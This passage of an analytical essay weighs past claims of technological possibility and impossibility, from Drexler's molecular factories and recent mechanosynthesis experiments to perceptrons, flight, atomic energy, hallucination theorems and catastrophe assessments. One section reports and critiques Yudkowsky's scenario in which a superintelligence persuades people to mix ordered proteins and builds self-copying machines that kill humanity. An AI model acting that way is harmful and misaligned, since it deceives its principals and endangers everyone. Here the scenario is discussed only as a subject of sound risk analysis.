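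But cells are much weaker evidence for Drexler's factory than for molecular machines in general. A ribosome is flexible, works in water, relies on the right part drifting in, and produces a chain that folds up by itself. Drexler's machines would be stiff, would hold their parts throughout assembly, and would work in a vacuum, because the molecular fragments needed to build diamond would react with air or water.

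Freitas and Merkle see no reason why machines could assemble only proteins in this way. That is a fair reply to someone who claims that assemblers are impossible, but not knowing why something would be impossible is only weak evidence that it is possible. They correctly add that one feasible design is enough to show feasibility, whereas a proof of impossibility has to rule out every design. But a design on paper counts only if it would work, which the critics doubted.

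### Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, made a more specific objection in 2001. The subheading of Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* asks how soon Drexler's robots will arrive and replies, "The simple answer is never". Freitas and Merkle quote his two reasons:

- Fat fingers: a typical reaction involves five to 15 atoms in a space about a nanometre across. Complete control would take a finger for each atom, and there isn't room.
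- Sticky fingers: the finger's own atoms will bond to the atom it carries, so it often won't be able to let go in the right place.

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters between the two men. Drexler wrote that his assemblers, like ribosomes, have no fingers that hold individual atoms. They bring whole molecules together, and the atoms in each molecule stay bonded without being held.

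Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he said that enzymes work only in water, and that nothing that works in water can make steel or a crystal of silicon. He asked what would do the enzyme's job in a dry machine. Drexler answered that the machine would control the molecules' positions. Its conveyors and arms would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart, and if two molecules gave the wrong product, the designer could change the angle at which they met or pick different molecules. Smalley replied that pushing molecules together usually produces some reaction other than the intended one. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

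Smalley's claim about water was too strong, since chemists already knew of enzymes that work in organic solvents with almost no water. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reports that by June 2004 Drexler, who co-founded the institute, had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim. Smalley's objection that the list of reactions would be short was better. It was an estimate of how many reactions would work, no longer a claim that physics forbids assemblers. Drexler had calculations to answer it, but no tested list of reactions.

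### An official verdict

The US Congress asked for a study of whether molecular self-assembly, in which parts drift together and join by themselves, was a feasible way to manufacture materials and devices. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) went beyond this request to consider whether manufacturing systems could build complex things with molecular precision, a question that covered Drexler's proposals. It said that the technical arguments "make use of accepted scientific knowledge" and identified no particular error in Drexler's calculations, but found them hard to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. It concluded that the speed, error rates, efficiency and range of reactions that such systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

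The committee also noted that a model can show a structure would be stable without showing how to build it. It compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket, and to studies of space elevators. Rockets reached space within half a century, but nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison doesn't favour either side.

The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce "experimental demonstrations that link to abstract models and guide long-term vision". This was sensible advice, because Drexler's margins gave good reason to think that some machine of this kind could exist, but his performance figures depended on reactions that nobody had tried. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and said it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. GiveWell notes that the society gave the subject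 only a couple of pages and seems to have had the earlier assemblers in mind, not the factory in *Nanosystems*.

### Plans and experiments

Freitas and Merkle led the Nanofactory Collaboration, which set out in the early 2000s to build Drexler's factory. It planned to place atoms on diamond, then assemble complicated structures under computer control, then do this in many places at once, and finally build a factory. It expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030. In 2004 Freitas and Merkle also suggested that the first assembler might arrive between 2015 and 2019. They got this range by noting that 45 years had separated the first hand-operated self-copying machine from the first automatic one, and adding 45 years to the date when a living amoeba was first assembled by hand from parts. They said the schedule depended more on money than on technical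 difficulty. Because the money never came, the forecast is hard to refute.

In 2023 a computational physicist reviewed the collaboration's publications and found that all were theoretical. One simulated a tip that carries two carbon atoms to a diamond surface. When the tip pulled away, leaving the carbon behind took about one electronvolt more energy than taking it back. (An electronvolt is a unit of energy suited to single atoms, and breaking a strong chemical bond takes about five.) A tip that held the carbon with germanium atoms failed to leave it on the surface four times out of five, and one with silicon atoms failed every time. This is the "sticky fingers" problem Smalley described, and it appeared in a calculation by people who thought he was wrong. In a later simulation the germanium tip succeeded every time, so the theorists could not settle the matter among themselves.

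One experimental group, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, joined but gave up on diamond after ten months. Imaging single atoms on a diamond surface is extremely difficult, and without an image nobody can tell whether a tip has left an atom behind. The group moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch. According to the National Research Council, researchers elsewhere had used microscope tips to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon, place single phosphorus atoms in it, and carry out a simple organic reaction step by step. Much of this work used electric current to break bonds, whereas Drexler wanted to make them by position alone. The physicist concluded in 2023 that the field was more or less dead.

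That verdict is out of date. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has published a series of experiments, with Freitas and Merkle among the co-authors. The group first made molecules that stand on a silicon surface and hold up a reactive fragment, as a co-author explains in Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025). Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues then turned such molecules into working tools (*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, 2025).

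A scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip just above a surface and measures the tiny current that leaks across the gap. It can image and move single atoms, but operators usually don't know exactly which atoms are at the end of the tip. Barrera and colleagues swapped the roles of tip and surface, so that the moving part ends in a flat patch of silicon, which is the workpiece, and the tools are identical molecules standing on the surface opposite. Each tool has three legs, a cage of atoms like a fragment of diamond, and a pair of carbon atoms on top under an iodine cap. The operator removes the cap with a voltage, lines the tool up with a chosen atom on the workpiece, and turns the voltage off. The two surfaces then approach and retreat repeatedly, each time 50 picometres closer (about a third of the distance between atoms in diamond), until a new image shows a change.

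Barrera and colleagues used this method to remove hydrogen atoms. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used it to add carbon. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the silicon to mark each spot, and the tool left a pair of carbon atoms there. They drew an X with nine pairs and joined other pairs end to end into four-atom chains. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, redesigned the tool to remove silicon atoms.

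| Task | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a chosen hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a pair of carbon atoms | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair to a chain of four | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair as well | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom | 163 of 163 | Blue and colleagues |

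Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a 2026 commentary by an advocate of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), concludes that in these limited systems fat and sticky fingers have turned out to be design problems. That is right, because a tool that carries carbon to a chosen site and releases it is a counterexample to the claim that no tool can. But Smalley's list is still short. All the results come from one company, the longest carbon chain has four atoms, and nobody has built diamond this way.

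This work is also very far from a factory. At the success rates in the table, all four carbon steps succeed together about 70% of the time. If each step worked 93% of the time, 100 steps in a row would succeed about once in 1,400 attempts. Mistakes can sometimes be corrected, because the microscope can check each step, and Blue and colleagues found and removed a stray silicon atom. But even 163 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2%.

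The carbon experiments were done at 4 kelvin, close to absolute zero. By the formula above, an arm at that temperature strays only about a ninth as far as at room temperature. Silicon removal also worked at 77 kelvin. An arm that placed one pair of carbon atoms every second would need about 800 quadrillion years to build a kilogram. To meet Drexler's target of 10,000 seconds, about 2.5 quadrillion arms would each have to place a million pairs a second. Ventura (2026), in *Engines of Creation at 40*, still calls the factory a long-term goal.

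### Yudkowsky's lower bound

Eliezer Yudkowsky brought Drexler's machines into the debate about AI. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, he described a superintelligence that emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, and persuades someone to mix the results in a beaker. The proteins form a simple factory that builds better machinery, which then builds "diamondoid bacteria" that copy themselves using sunlight and elements in the air. The bacteria spread around the world, enter people's bodies and strike at once. Yudkowsky called this a lower bound, meaning a superintelligence would do at least this well, and he cited the analysis of what nanotechnology could physically achieve.

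In *Nanosystems*, Drexler's lower bounds are about how well a finished machine would perform. Yudkowsky uses "lower bound" for what an AI could reach from present tools, quickly and without being caught, which is a much stronger claim. Drexler's margins don't support it because they don't apply to the route from present tools to the finished machine.

The recent experiments don't support it much either. They used microscopes, vacuum chambers and stiff materials from the start, whereas Yudkowsky's AI would start with proteins in water and work up to stiff machines. Drexler also prefers to start with soft materials, but the physicist Richard Jones told GiveWell that he doubted anyone could get from soft machines to hard ones. The physicist who dismissed the field in 2023 had a similar doubt, asking why a wobbly biological robot would hold a tip better than a computer-controlled microscope,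 and how it would stop two tips from sticking to each other.

Another critic argued that a free-living diamond machine would be worse than a bacterium at almost everything. Placing carbon on diamond requires a high vacuum, but a machine the size of a cell has to bring in raw materials, and some gas would leak in with them. Without liquid inside, its parts would clump together. Its catalysts would have to bend to work, while its arms would have to stay rigid. One reader replied that such lists consider one fix at a time. If electricity or a moving rod carried power through the wall, for example, the machine wouldn't need fuel molecules inside its vacuum. The reader also suggested that a dry factory wouldn't need to reproduce as fast as bacteria, because engineered bacteria could do the reproducing while dry machines made whatever bacteria can't.

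Other readers took "diamondoid bacteria" as shorthand for engineered organisms that use materials evolution never tried. This makes the scenario more plausible, but it gives up the support of *Nanosystems*, whose calculations are about stiff machines. (Whether the failure of one example should lower anyone's confidence in the wider claim about AI is a separate question.)

### Can AI do without experiments?

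The physicist guessed that, at the 2023 rate of research, Drexler's factories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. He didn't expect AI to speed this up much within a decade. Good simulations of molecules can take weeks and are only approximate. Experiments are even slower, because researchers have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last attempt failed.

Several readers objected that by assuming there would be no intelligence explosion, he had left out the kind of AI that worries Yudkowsky. They added that a patient AI could wait weeks for a simulation, that it could put almost unlimited labour into theory, and that robots could run its experiments. He had already partly answered the last point by arguing that an automated laboratory is a huge project in itself, and that an AI couldn't build one with nanotechnology it didn't yet have.

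The Ottawa experiments give some idea of how much theory can do alone. When the original tool pulls away from bare silicon, either the bond holding the carbon to the tool breaks or the carbon stays on the tool, sometimes bringing a silicon atom with it. Blue and colleagues calculated that the bond to the tool and the new bond to the silicon differed in strength by only 0.03 electronvolts, too little to predict the outcome. The tool left its carbon on the silicon in 107 of 197 tries. They then replaced the germanium atom under the carbon pair with a carbon atom. The calculated difference grew to 0.3 electronvolts, in favour of the carbon staying on the tool, and the carbon stayed there in all 163 tries.

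Theory was reliable when the margin was wide, as Drexler had said it would be. An AI could search for reactions with wide margins and so need fewer experiments, but it would miss some reactions that work. On silicon covered with hydrogen, Cowie and colleagues calculated a margin of only 0.06 electronvolts, yet the tool put its carbon in the right place 93% of the time. Comparing bond strengths would not have identified that reaction as promising.

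AI is also beginning to do some of the laboratory work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have built an AI system that moves individual molecules to make custom materials. Ventura describes laboratories where software and robots plan and carry out materials experiments, and notes that AI can now predict and design proteins, which is the first step on Yudkowsky's route. The need for experiments therefore probably limits progress less than it seemed to in 2023. The hardest step on that route is still going from protein machines to stiff ones. Nobody has demonstrated it, so an AI would have very little data for working out how to do it at the first attempt.

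## How past claims of possibility and impossibility turned out

Drexler's argument is still unsettled after forty years, but many other claims about what is possible are old enough to check against what happened. Some rested on theorems and others on an expert's judgement. The theorems have held up well, and most of the mistakes came from applying them to cases they didn't cover.

### Perceptrons

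In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed perceptrons, early neural networks that learned to sort pictures. A perceptron has a layer of fixed detectors, each of which responds to part of the picture. An output unit multiplies each detector's signal by a weight, adds up the results, and produces a "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Training changes only the weights and the threshold.

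The simplest task that defeats a single unit of this sort is "exclusive or", which is to say whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Let each input be 0 or 1, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and a threshold $\theta$. To give the right answers, the unit needs:

- both inputs off, answer "no": $0 \le \theta$
- only the first on, answer "yes": $w_1 > \theta$
- only the second on, answer "yes": $w_2 > \theta$
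- both on, answer "no": $w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$

The two middle conditions imply that $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. Since $\theta$ isn't negative, $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$, which contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works. Adding a unit that switches on only when both inputs are on, and feeds into the output with a weight of −2, solves the problem. With $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and $\theta = 0.5$, the totals for the four cases are 0, 1, 1 and 0, as required.

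In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) proved similar results about larger tasks. For example, a perceptron whose detectors each cover only a small area can't determine whether a figure is all in one piece. A long figure can be in two pieces such that redrawing either end joins them, but redrawing both ends leaves it in two pieces. If the perceptron classifies the original figure and both joined versions correctly, redrawing either end must raise its total from below the threshold to above it. Because no detector covers both ends, redrawing both raises the total by the sum of the two increases. The total is then even further above the threshold, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the last figure as being in one piece.

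These theorems are still true, but many people took them to show that neural networks in general were a dead end. Minsky and Papert encouraged this conclusion, although they had no theorem about networks with several trainable layers. They had only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. Papert wrote in *One AI or Many?* (1988) that the book had "really demonstrated something much less" than its readers thought. He said more than half of it was about surprising things perceptrons could do, but admitted that hostility had partly motivated the work, because he and Minsky thought the field was wasting money and effort.

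Researchers already knew in 1961 that adding a layer to a neural network would let it compute exclusive or, but they lacked a good way to train the extra layer. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford tried repeatedly to do so, failed, and moved on to filters for antennas and telephone lines. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method that works out how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error. Papert was unimpressed that one such network needed 2,232 training examples to learn exclusive or. However, all of today's leading AI systems are networks with many trained layers.

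Anyone who checked the theorems' assumptions in 1969 could have seen that they didn't cover these networks. That wouldn't have shown that a training method was coming, and the failed attempts were a fair reason for doubt. But those failures were evidence about the methods people had tried, and much weaker than a proof.

### Learning a language

In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold studied a learner that receives correct sentences one at a time and has to work out which language they come from. The learner succeeds if it eventually identifies the right language and never changes its answer.

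Sets of whole numbers can stand in for languages. Suppose one set contains every number from 0 up, another every number from −1 up, the next every number from −2 up, and so on, while one last set contains all whole numbers, negative and positive. A teacher lists the members of one of these sets, starting with 0, 1, 2 and so on. A good learner must eventually guess "from 0 up", since that might be the set. The teacher then lists −1 and further positive numbers until the learner guesses "from −1 up", then lists −2, and so on forever. The full list contains every whole number, but the learner never settles on an answer.

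Gold proved that even for some simple families of languages, no method can always identify the right language from example sentences, as *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) explains. Many linguists took this as evidence that children are born knowing a lot about grammar. But the theorem implies only that a learner needs some restriction on the possible languages or on how the examples arrive, and that restriction doesn't have to be inborn knowledge of grammar. The teacher in the proof picks examples to mislead the learner, which parents don't do. The learner also has to identify the language exactly, whereas adults with slightly different grammars can still understand each other.

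Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept the hostile teacher and changed the goal. Their learner only has to produce new sentences in the language, and it must eventually stop making mistakes. With the sets of numbers this is easy, because any positive number the teacher hasn't listed is in every set. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some method works for every countable list of infinite languages. The obvious general method, generating from the first language on the list that fits the examples, can fail. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) points out that it gets stuck if an earlier language on the list contains the true one.

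The number learner succeeds partly because it never outputs a negative number, even when the set contains them. Gold's difficulty returns when the learner must also cover the whole language. *On the Limits of Language Generation* proved that, for most collections of languages, no model in a large class of language models can do this without making mistakes.

The positive theorem sets no general limit on how many examples the learner needs, but *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) notes that a fixed number is enough if the list of languages is finite. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why real language models write grammatical English after a feasible amount of training. Their success is better evidence about learning grammar than either theorem, although they are trained on far more text than any child hears.

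### Protein folding

Biologists spent decades trying to predict a protein's folded shape from its chain of amino acids. Computer scientists studied simplified versions of the problem. The blog post *What is the hydrophobic-polar (HP) model?* describes one in which the chain lies on a grid and each link is either H, which avoids water, or P, which doesn't. Each pair of Hs that touch on the grid without being neighbours in the chain lowers the energy by one. The chain HPPH has the lowest energy when it bends into a square, because the Hs at its two ends then touch.

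Finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is much harder for longer chains. Ron Unger and John Moult proved in *Finding the lowest free energy conformation of a protein...* (1993) that the problem is NP-hard in a grid model, and Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved a similar result for the HP model in *Protein folding in the hydrophobic-hydrophilic (HP) model is NP-complete* (1998). The blog post summarises this as "no efficient algorithm", but omits that this assumes P ≠ NP and concerns worst-case chains.

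Unger and Moult suggested that real proteins can't be searching for the lowest energy overall. *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction* (1992) gave an earlier proof but interpreted it more carefully. The paper applied the result only to algorithms and left open how the difficulty of the computation relates to the behaviour of molecules.

In 2020 Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. According to *AI and the problems of protein folding*, the program learned from more than 100,000 known structures and a much larger collection of related sequences, but it doesn't explain the path a chain takes as it folds. Its success didn't refute the proofs that protein folding is computationally hard. Those proofs use chains that encode other hard puzzles, and biologists rarely encounter anything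 like them because evolution mostly keeps proteins that fold reliably.

Yudkowsky has argued that AI's success at predicting protein folding was foreseeable because natural proteins fold reliably. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic*, a post on LessWrong, objects that reliable folding doesn't show that anyone could learn to predict the folded shape. The objection is sound, since a computer can encrypt a message quickly and reliably, yet nobody can learn to predict a good cipher's output from examples. But the post goes too far in claiming that a program specialised in natural proteins is bound to fail on others. Researchers have since designed many proteins unlike any in nature, and a good number fold as the programs predict.

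### Flight and atomic energy

Simon Newcomb, one of the most respected American astronomers of his time, based his argument against flying machines on how weight and wing area grow with size. Doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so small machines have the advantage. He concluded in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901) that the first successful flying machine would "carry nothing heavier than an insect".

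The geometry is correct, but lift also grows with the square of speed, so the doubled machine can support itself by flying about 41% faster. Newcomb knew that enough speed could support any weight, but he objected in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906) that a fast machine could never land safely, because it would fall as soon as it stopped. He also accepted Alexander Graham Bell's point that the law of size applies only to machines of the same design. He still thought it as certain as any physical fact that "no possible combination of known substances, known forms of machinery" and known forces would carry people long distances by air.

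By then Orville and Wilbur Wright had already flown. Orville's telegram of December 17, 1903, which *The Achievement of Flight* reproduces, reports four flights, the longest lasting 57 seconds. Their aircraft was made of wood, cloth and wire, with a petrol engine of about 12 horsepower. Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in stages in 1911, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* contrasted his journey with Newcomb's words.

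Newcomb had compared flight to squaring the circle, an ancient geometry problem that mathematicians had proved impossible. But that problem allows only a compass and an unmarked ruler, so a proof can cover everything anyone could do with them. Even marking the ruler makes some impossible constructions possible, such as trisecting an angle. Newcomb's claim about flight covered "known forms of machinery", which isn't an exact list, and he had considered only a few of the possible combinations.

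In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal" and the knowledge of the time was talking moonshine. He had good reason to say so. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* explains that speeding up enough protons to break atomic nuclei took far more energy than the broken nuclei released. Some newspapers left out his qualifications. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved hopes of using atomic energy to be moonshine.

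Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech and thought of a way round the problem. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them and nobody has to accelerate them. If a neutron broke a nucleus and two more neutrons came out, those could break two more nuclei, and so on. After 80 doublings, about $10^{24}$ nuclei would break at once, as many as there are in half a kilogram of uranium. Rutherford's calculation assumed that the experimenter would have to supply the energy to start every reaction, but in a chain reaction each one starts the next.

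Szilard had found a gap in the argument against atomic energy, but he hadn't shown that anyone could produce that energy. He didn't know which element would work, and beryllium, an early favourite, turned out not to. The decisive evidence came when chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938. Enrico Fermi's team achieved a controlled chain reaction in Chicago in 1942, nine years after the moonshine remark (Wattenberg, 1993, *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*). Rutherford's qualified statement was true when he made it, unlike Newcomb's, which was false even of the materials and engines of his day.

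People now use Szilard's story to argue for taking AI risk seriously. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells how Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", then explained that he meant 10%. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if people might die of it. Rabi was right, and a chance of that size amply justified more experiments. But the story is a better argument for investigating a possible danger than for any particular estimate of its likelihood.

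### Limits that held

Some limits have held despite enormous efforts to beat them. For centuries, inventors have tried to build machines that produce more energy than they take in, and none has succeeded. Heat pumps are subject to the same limit. A heat pump may deliver three units of heat for each unit of electricity, but it draws the other two from the air or ground outside.

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that every noisy communication channel has a capacity. Below that rate, a suitable code can make errors as rare as anyone likes, and above it no code can. For a channel with a range of frequencies $B$ and a signal $S/N$ times as strong as the noise, with the noise spread evenly over the frequencies, the capacity in bits per second is

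$$C = B \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right).$$

A telephone line that carries 3,000 hertz, with a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise, has a capacity of about 30,000 bits per second. In the 1990s, ordinary modems reached 33,600 on good lines. Later ones reached 56,000 because internet providers had connected to the telephone network digitally, which removed one source of noise. Broadband then used a much wider range of frequencies on the same copper wires. Engineers raised speeds by increasing the bandwidth or the signal-to-noise ratio, without ever exceeding the capacity given by Shannon's formula.

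The limit on sorting is even easier to prove. Three items can be in six different orders. Each comparison of two items has two possible results, so two comparisons can distinguish only four orders, and some cases need a third. In general, $n$ items have $n!$ possible orders, so the worst case takes at least $\log_2(n!)$ comparisons. For a million items that is about 18.5 million. The limit applies only to programs that sort by comparing items. A program can sort a million six-digit numbers without comparing any of them by putting them into piles by their last digit, then by the digit before it, and so on, which takes six million placements.

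All three limits use exact terms and cover every method within those terms, including ones nobody has thought of. Their assumptions also closely match the real cases. Telephone lines have limited bandwidth and noise, and the law of energy conservation has passed many experimental tests. By contrast, a perceptron with one trainable layer was a poor model of neural networks in general, and one aircraft built at different sizes was a poor model of everything an engineer might try.

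### Must language models hallucinate?

Language models sometimes produce confident falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Several recent papers claim to prove that hallucination is inevitable, but they define it differently.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, count any difference between a model's answers and a computable "ground truth" as a hallucination. They use the same method as the proof about the halting problem. They number all the questions, number the models on some list, and define a ground truth in which the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once.

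The proof by Xu and colleagues shows that for every model there is some possible truth that it gets wrong, but not that any model must be wrong about a particular fact, such as the capital of France. A pocket calculator also "hallucinates" in this sense, because someone could define the true value of 2 + 2 as something other than what it displays. The paper applies the result to models used as "general problem solvers", but nobody needs a model that matches every computable function.

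The theorem also gives no error rate. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorem and proves that, with enough good training data, hallucinations can still become extremely rare. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes Xu and colleagues' result to mean that models need outside help, such as a search engine. Such help may be useful, but the theorem is a poor reason for it, because a model combined with a search engine and a fixed database is also a computable system and so has the same limitation.

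This theorem also applies to programs that decline to answer, because "I don't know" differs from the right answer and so counts as a hallucination. In the ordinary sense of the word, though, a program that always says "I don't know" never hallucinates.

Adam Kalai and colleagues came closer to practice in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), proving that ordinary training produces errors even when the training data contain none. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. If many birthdays in the data appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, just as a naturalist who keeps finding new species can expect to find more. If a fifth of the birthday facts appear only once, a model that has simply learned to imitate its data should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

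A model can avoid this result by declining to answer. A program that looks up answers in a reliable table and says "I don't know" to everything else makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues partly blame the way developers score models. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing can only raise the score. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, a right one gains one, and "I don't know" still scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

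OpenAI's 2025 measurements show how much declining to answer can reduce a model's errors. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, o4-mini declined 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong, while the share of right answers fell only from 24% to 22%. No theorem about the inevitability of errors could have predicted such a large difference, though these rates are for deliberately difficult questions and can't be applied to everyday use or to later models.

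The definition of hallucination also matters in Kalai's earlier work with Santosh Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a "fact" in their framework is a statement that could appear in the source documents. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. A new, correct theorem would count as a hallucination.

Gold's theorem also bears on hallucination detection. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a detector trained only on correct statements faces the same obstacle as Gold's learner, and so can't work for most collections of languages. The obstacle disappears if the detector also gets examples labelled as false. Developers can supply such examples, so the result is useful mainly as advice about what data to collect.

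### The missing base rate

These cases can't show how often claims of impossibility turn out to be wrong, because people remember the spectacular mistakes and rarely collect quotations from experts who correctly dismissed an idea that then disappeared. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, for example, calls Minsky and Papert's remark about sterile extensions the greatest misjudgement in the history of modern technology.

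In a 1901 article, Newcomb was wrong to doubt flying machines but right to mock a project, partly funded by Congress, to make rain in Texas by setting off dynamite in the sky. People quote him only on flight. He also warned against reasoning that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible", and that warning was sound despite his mistake about aircraft.

People also easily forget failed promises, such as the early schedules for molecular nanotechnology. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) checked 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener described in 1967 as very likely. Fewer than half arrived by the end of the century. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, far more than in other fields. That is some reason to take forecasts about computing more seriously, but Kahn and Wiener were not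 forecasting machines more intelligent than people.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) provides the closest thing to a base rate for claims of impossibility. Wise compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, so his results don't justify generally trusting or distrusting sceptics. Expertise in the relevant field made no difference to accuracy. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which is a reason for caution about detailed accounts of what advanced AI would do to society.

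*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a significant difference to accuracy. All three studies combine forecasts made for many different reasons. None gives a separate success rate for claims that something is impossible in principle, or for the smaller group of claims that rest on a theorem.

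## How possible catastrophes have been assessed

Without a useful base rate, judging whether a possible catastrophe is a real danger requires evidence about that particular catastrophe. Physicists examined such evidence for a bomb that might ignite the air and a collider that might make black holes, and they dismissed both dangers. Biologists did the same for a kind of bacterium that does not exist yet, and advised against ever making it. AI researchers have an advantage over both groups because they can test many of their worries on existing systems.

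### Igniting the atmosphere

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. If the bomb made the air hot enough, nitrogen nuclei would collide and fuse. The energy released would heat the surrounding air, and the reaction might spread around the world. No law of physics forbids this kind of fusion, so the risk depended on whether hot air would gain energy from fusion faster than it lost it.

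Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a classified report in 1946. Where they were unsure of a number, they chose one that exaggerated the danger. For example, they assumed that two nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they hit each other with enough energy. Later measurements suggest that this overstated the rate by a factor of at least two. Air this hot loses energy mainly through radiation. Its electrons come loose from their atoms and give off X-rays whenever a nucleus deflects them, and most of that energy escapes.

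The three physicists called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the safety factor. The reaction could sustain itself only if the factor fell below 1. The factor was lowest, about 1.6, at a temperature a little above 100 billion degrees.

That is uncomfortably close to 1, but no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The particles that fusion produces travel about 57 metres before they stop, so they would carry their energy out of a much smaller ball of air. Heating a ball of that radius to 100 billion degrees would take the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of uranium, whereas the first atomic bomb fissioned about a kilogram of plutonium. The 1,500-tonne figure assumes that all the energy would go into the air, but the physicists thought that at most 1% would.

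They still did not claim certainty. They mentioned the "distant possibility" of "some other less simple mode of burning", and called for further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Like Drexler's safety margins, theirs could not cover a process they had left out. In 1954 a hydrogen bomb designed at Los Alamos, where the three had worked, released about two and a half times the predicted energy because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing. An error of that size would have exceeded a safety factor of 1.6, but it would not have closed the enormous shortfall in energy.

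The 1946 report was written too late to settle the common claim that physicists tested the first bomb in 1945 without knowing whether it would destroy the world. But Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote another report on the subject in 1943. Hans Bethe (1946), who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, discussed the worry publicly in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, calling it "very well taken" and saying that it needed detailed examination. The Navy was then planning to explode a bomb underwater, and the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that nobody has enough imagination to foresee what might happen "when we push far into new territory".

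In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that no explosion could ignite the Earth's air or oceans. They also calculated that a bomb of 20 million megatons, 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever tested, could ignite the oceans if they had 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. This calculation is more reassuring than the conclusion alone, because it shows how far real conditions are from dangerous ones.

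### Black holes and old stars

In 2008 the physics laboratory CERN was about to start the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together. In some theories, space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at tiny distances. If one of these theories is right, the collider might make microscopic black holes. Nearly all physicists accept Stephen Hawking's calculation that such a black hole would evaporate almost at once. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) assumed that it would not evaporate, and asked whether it could then swallow the Earth.

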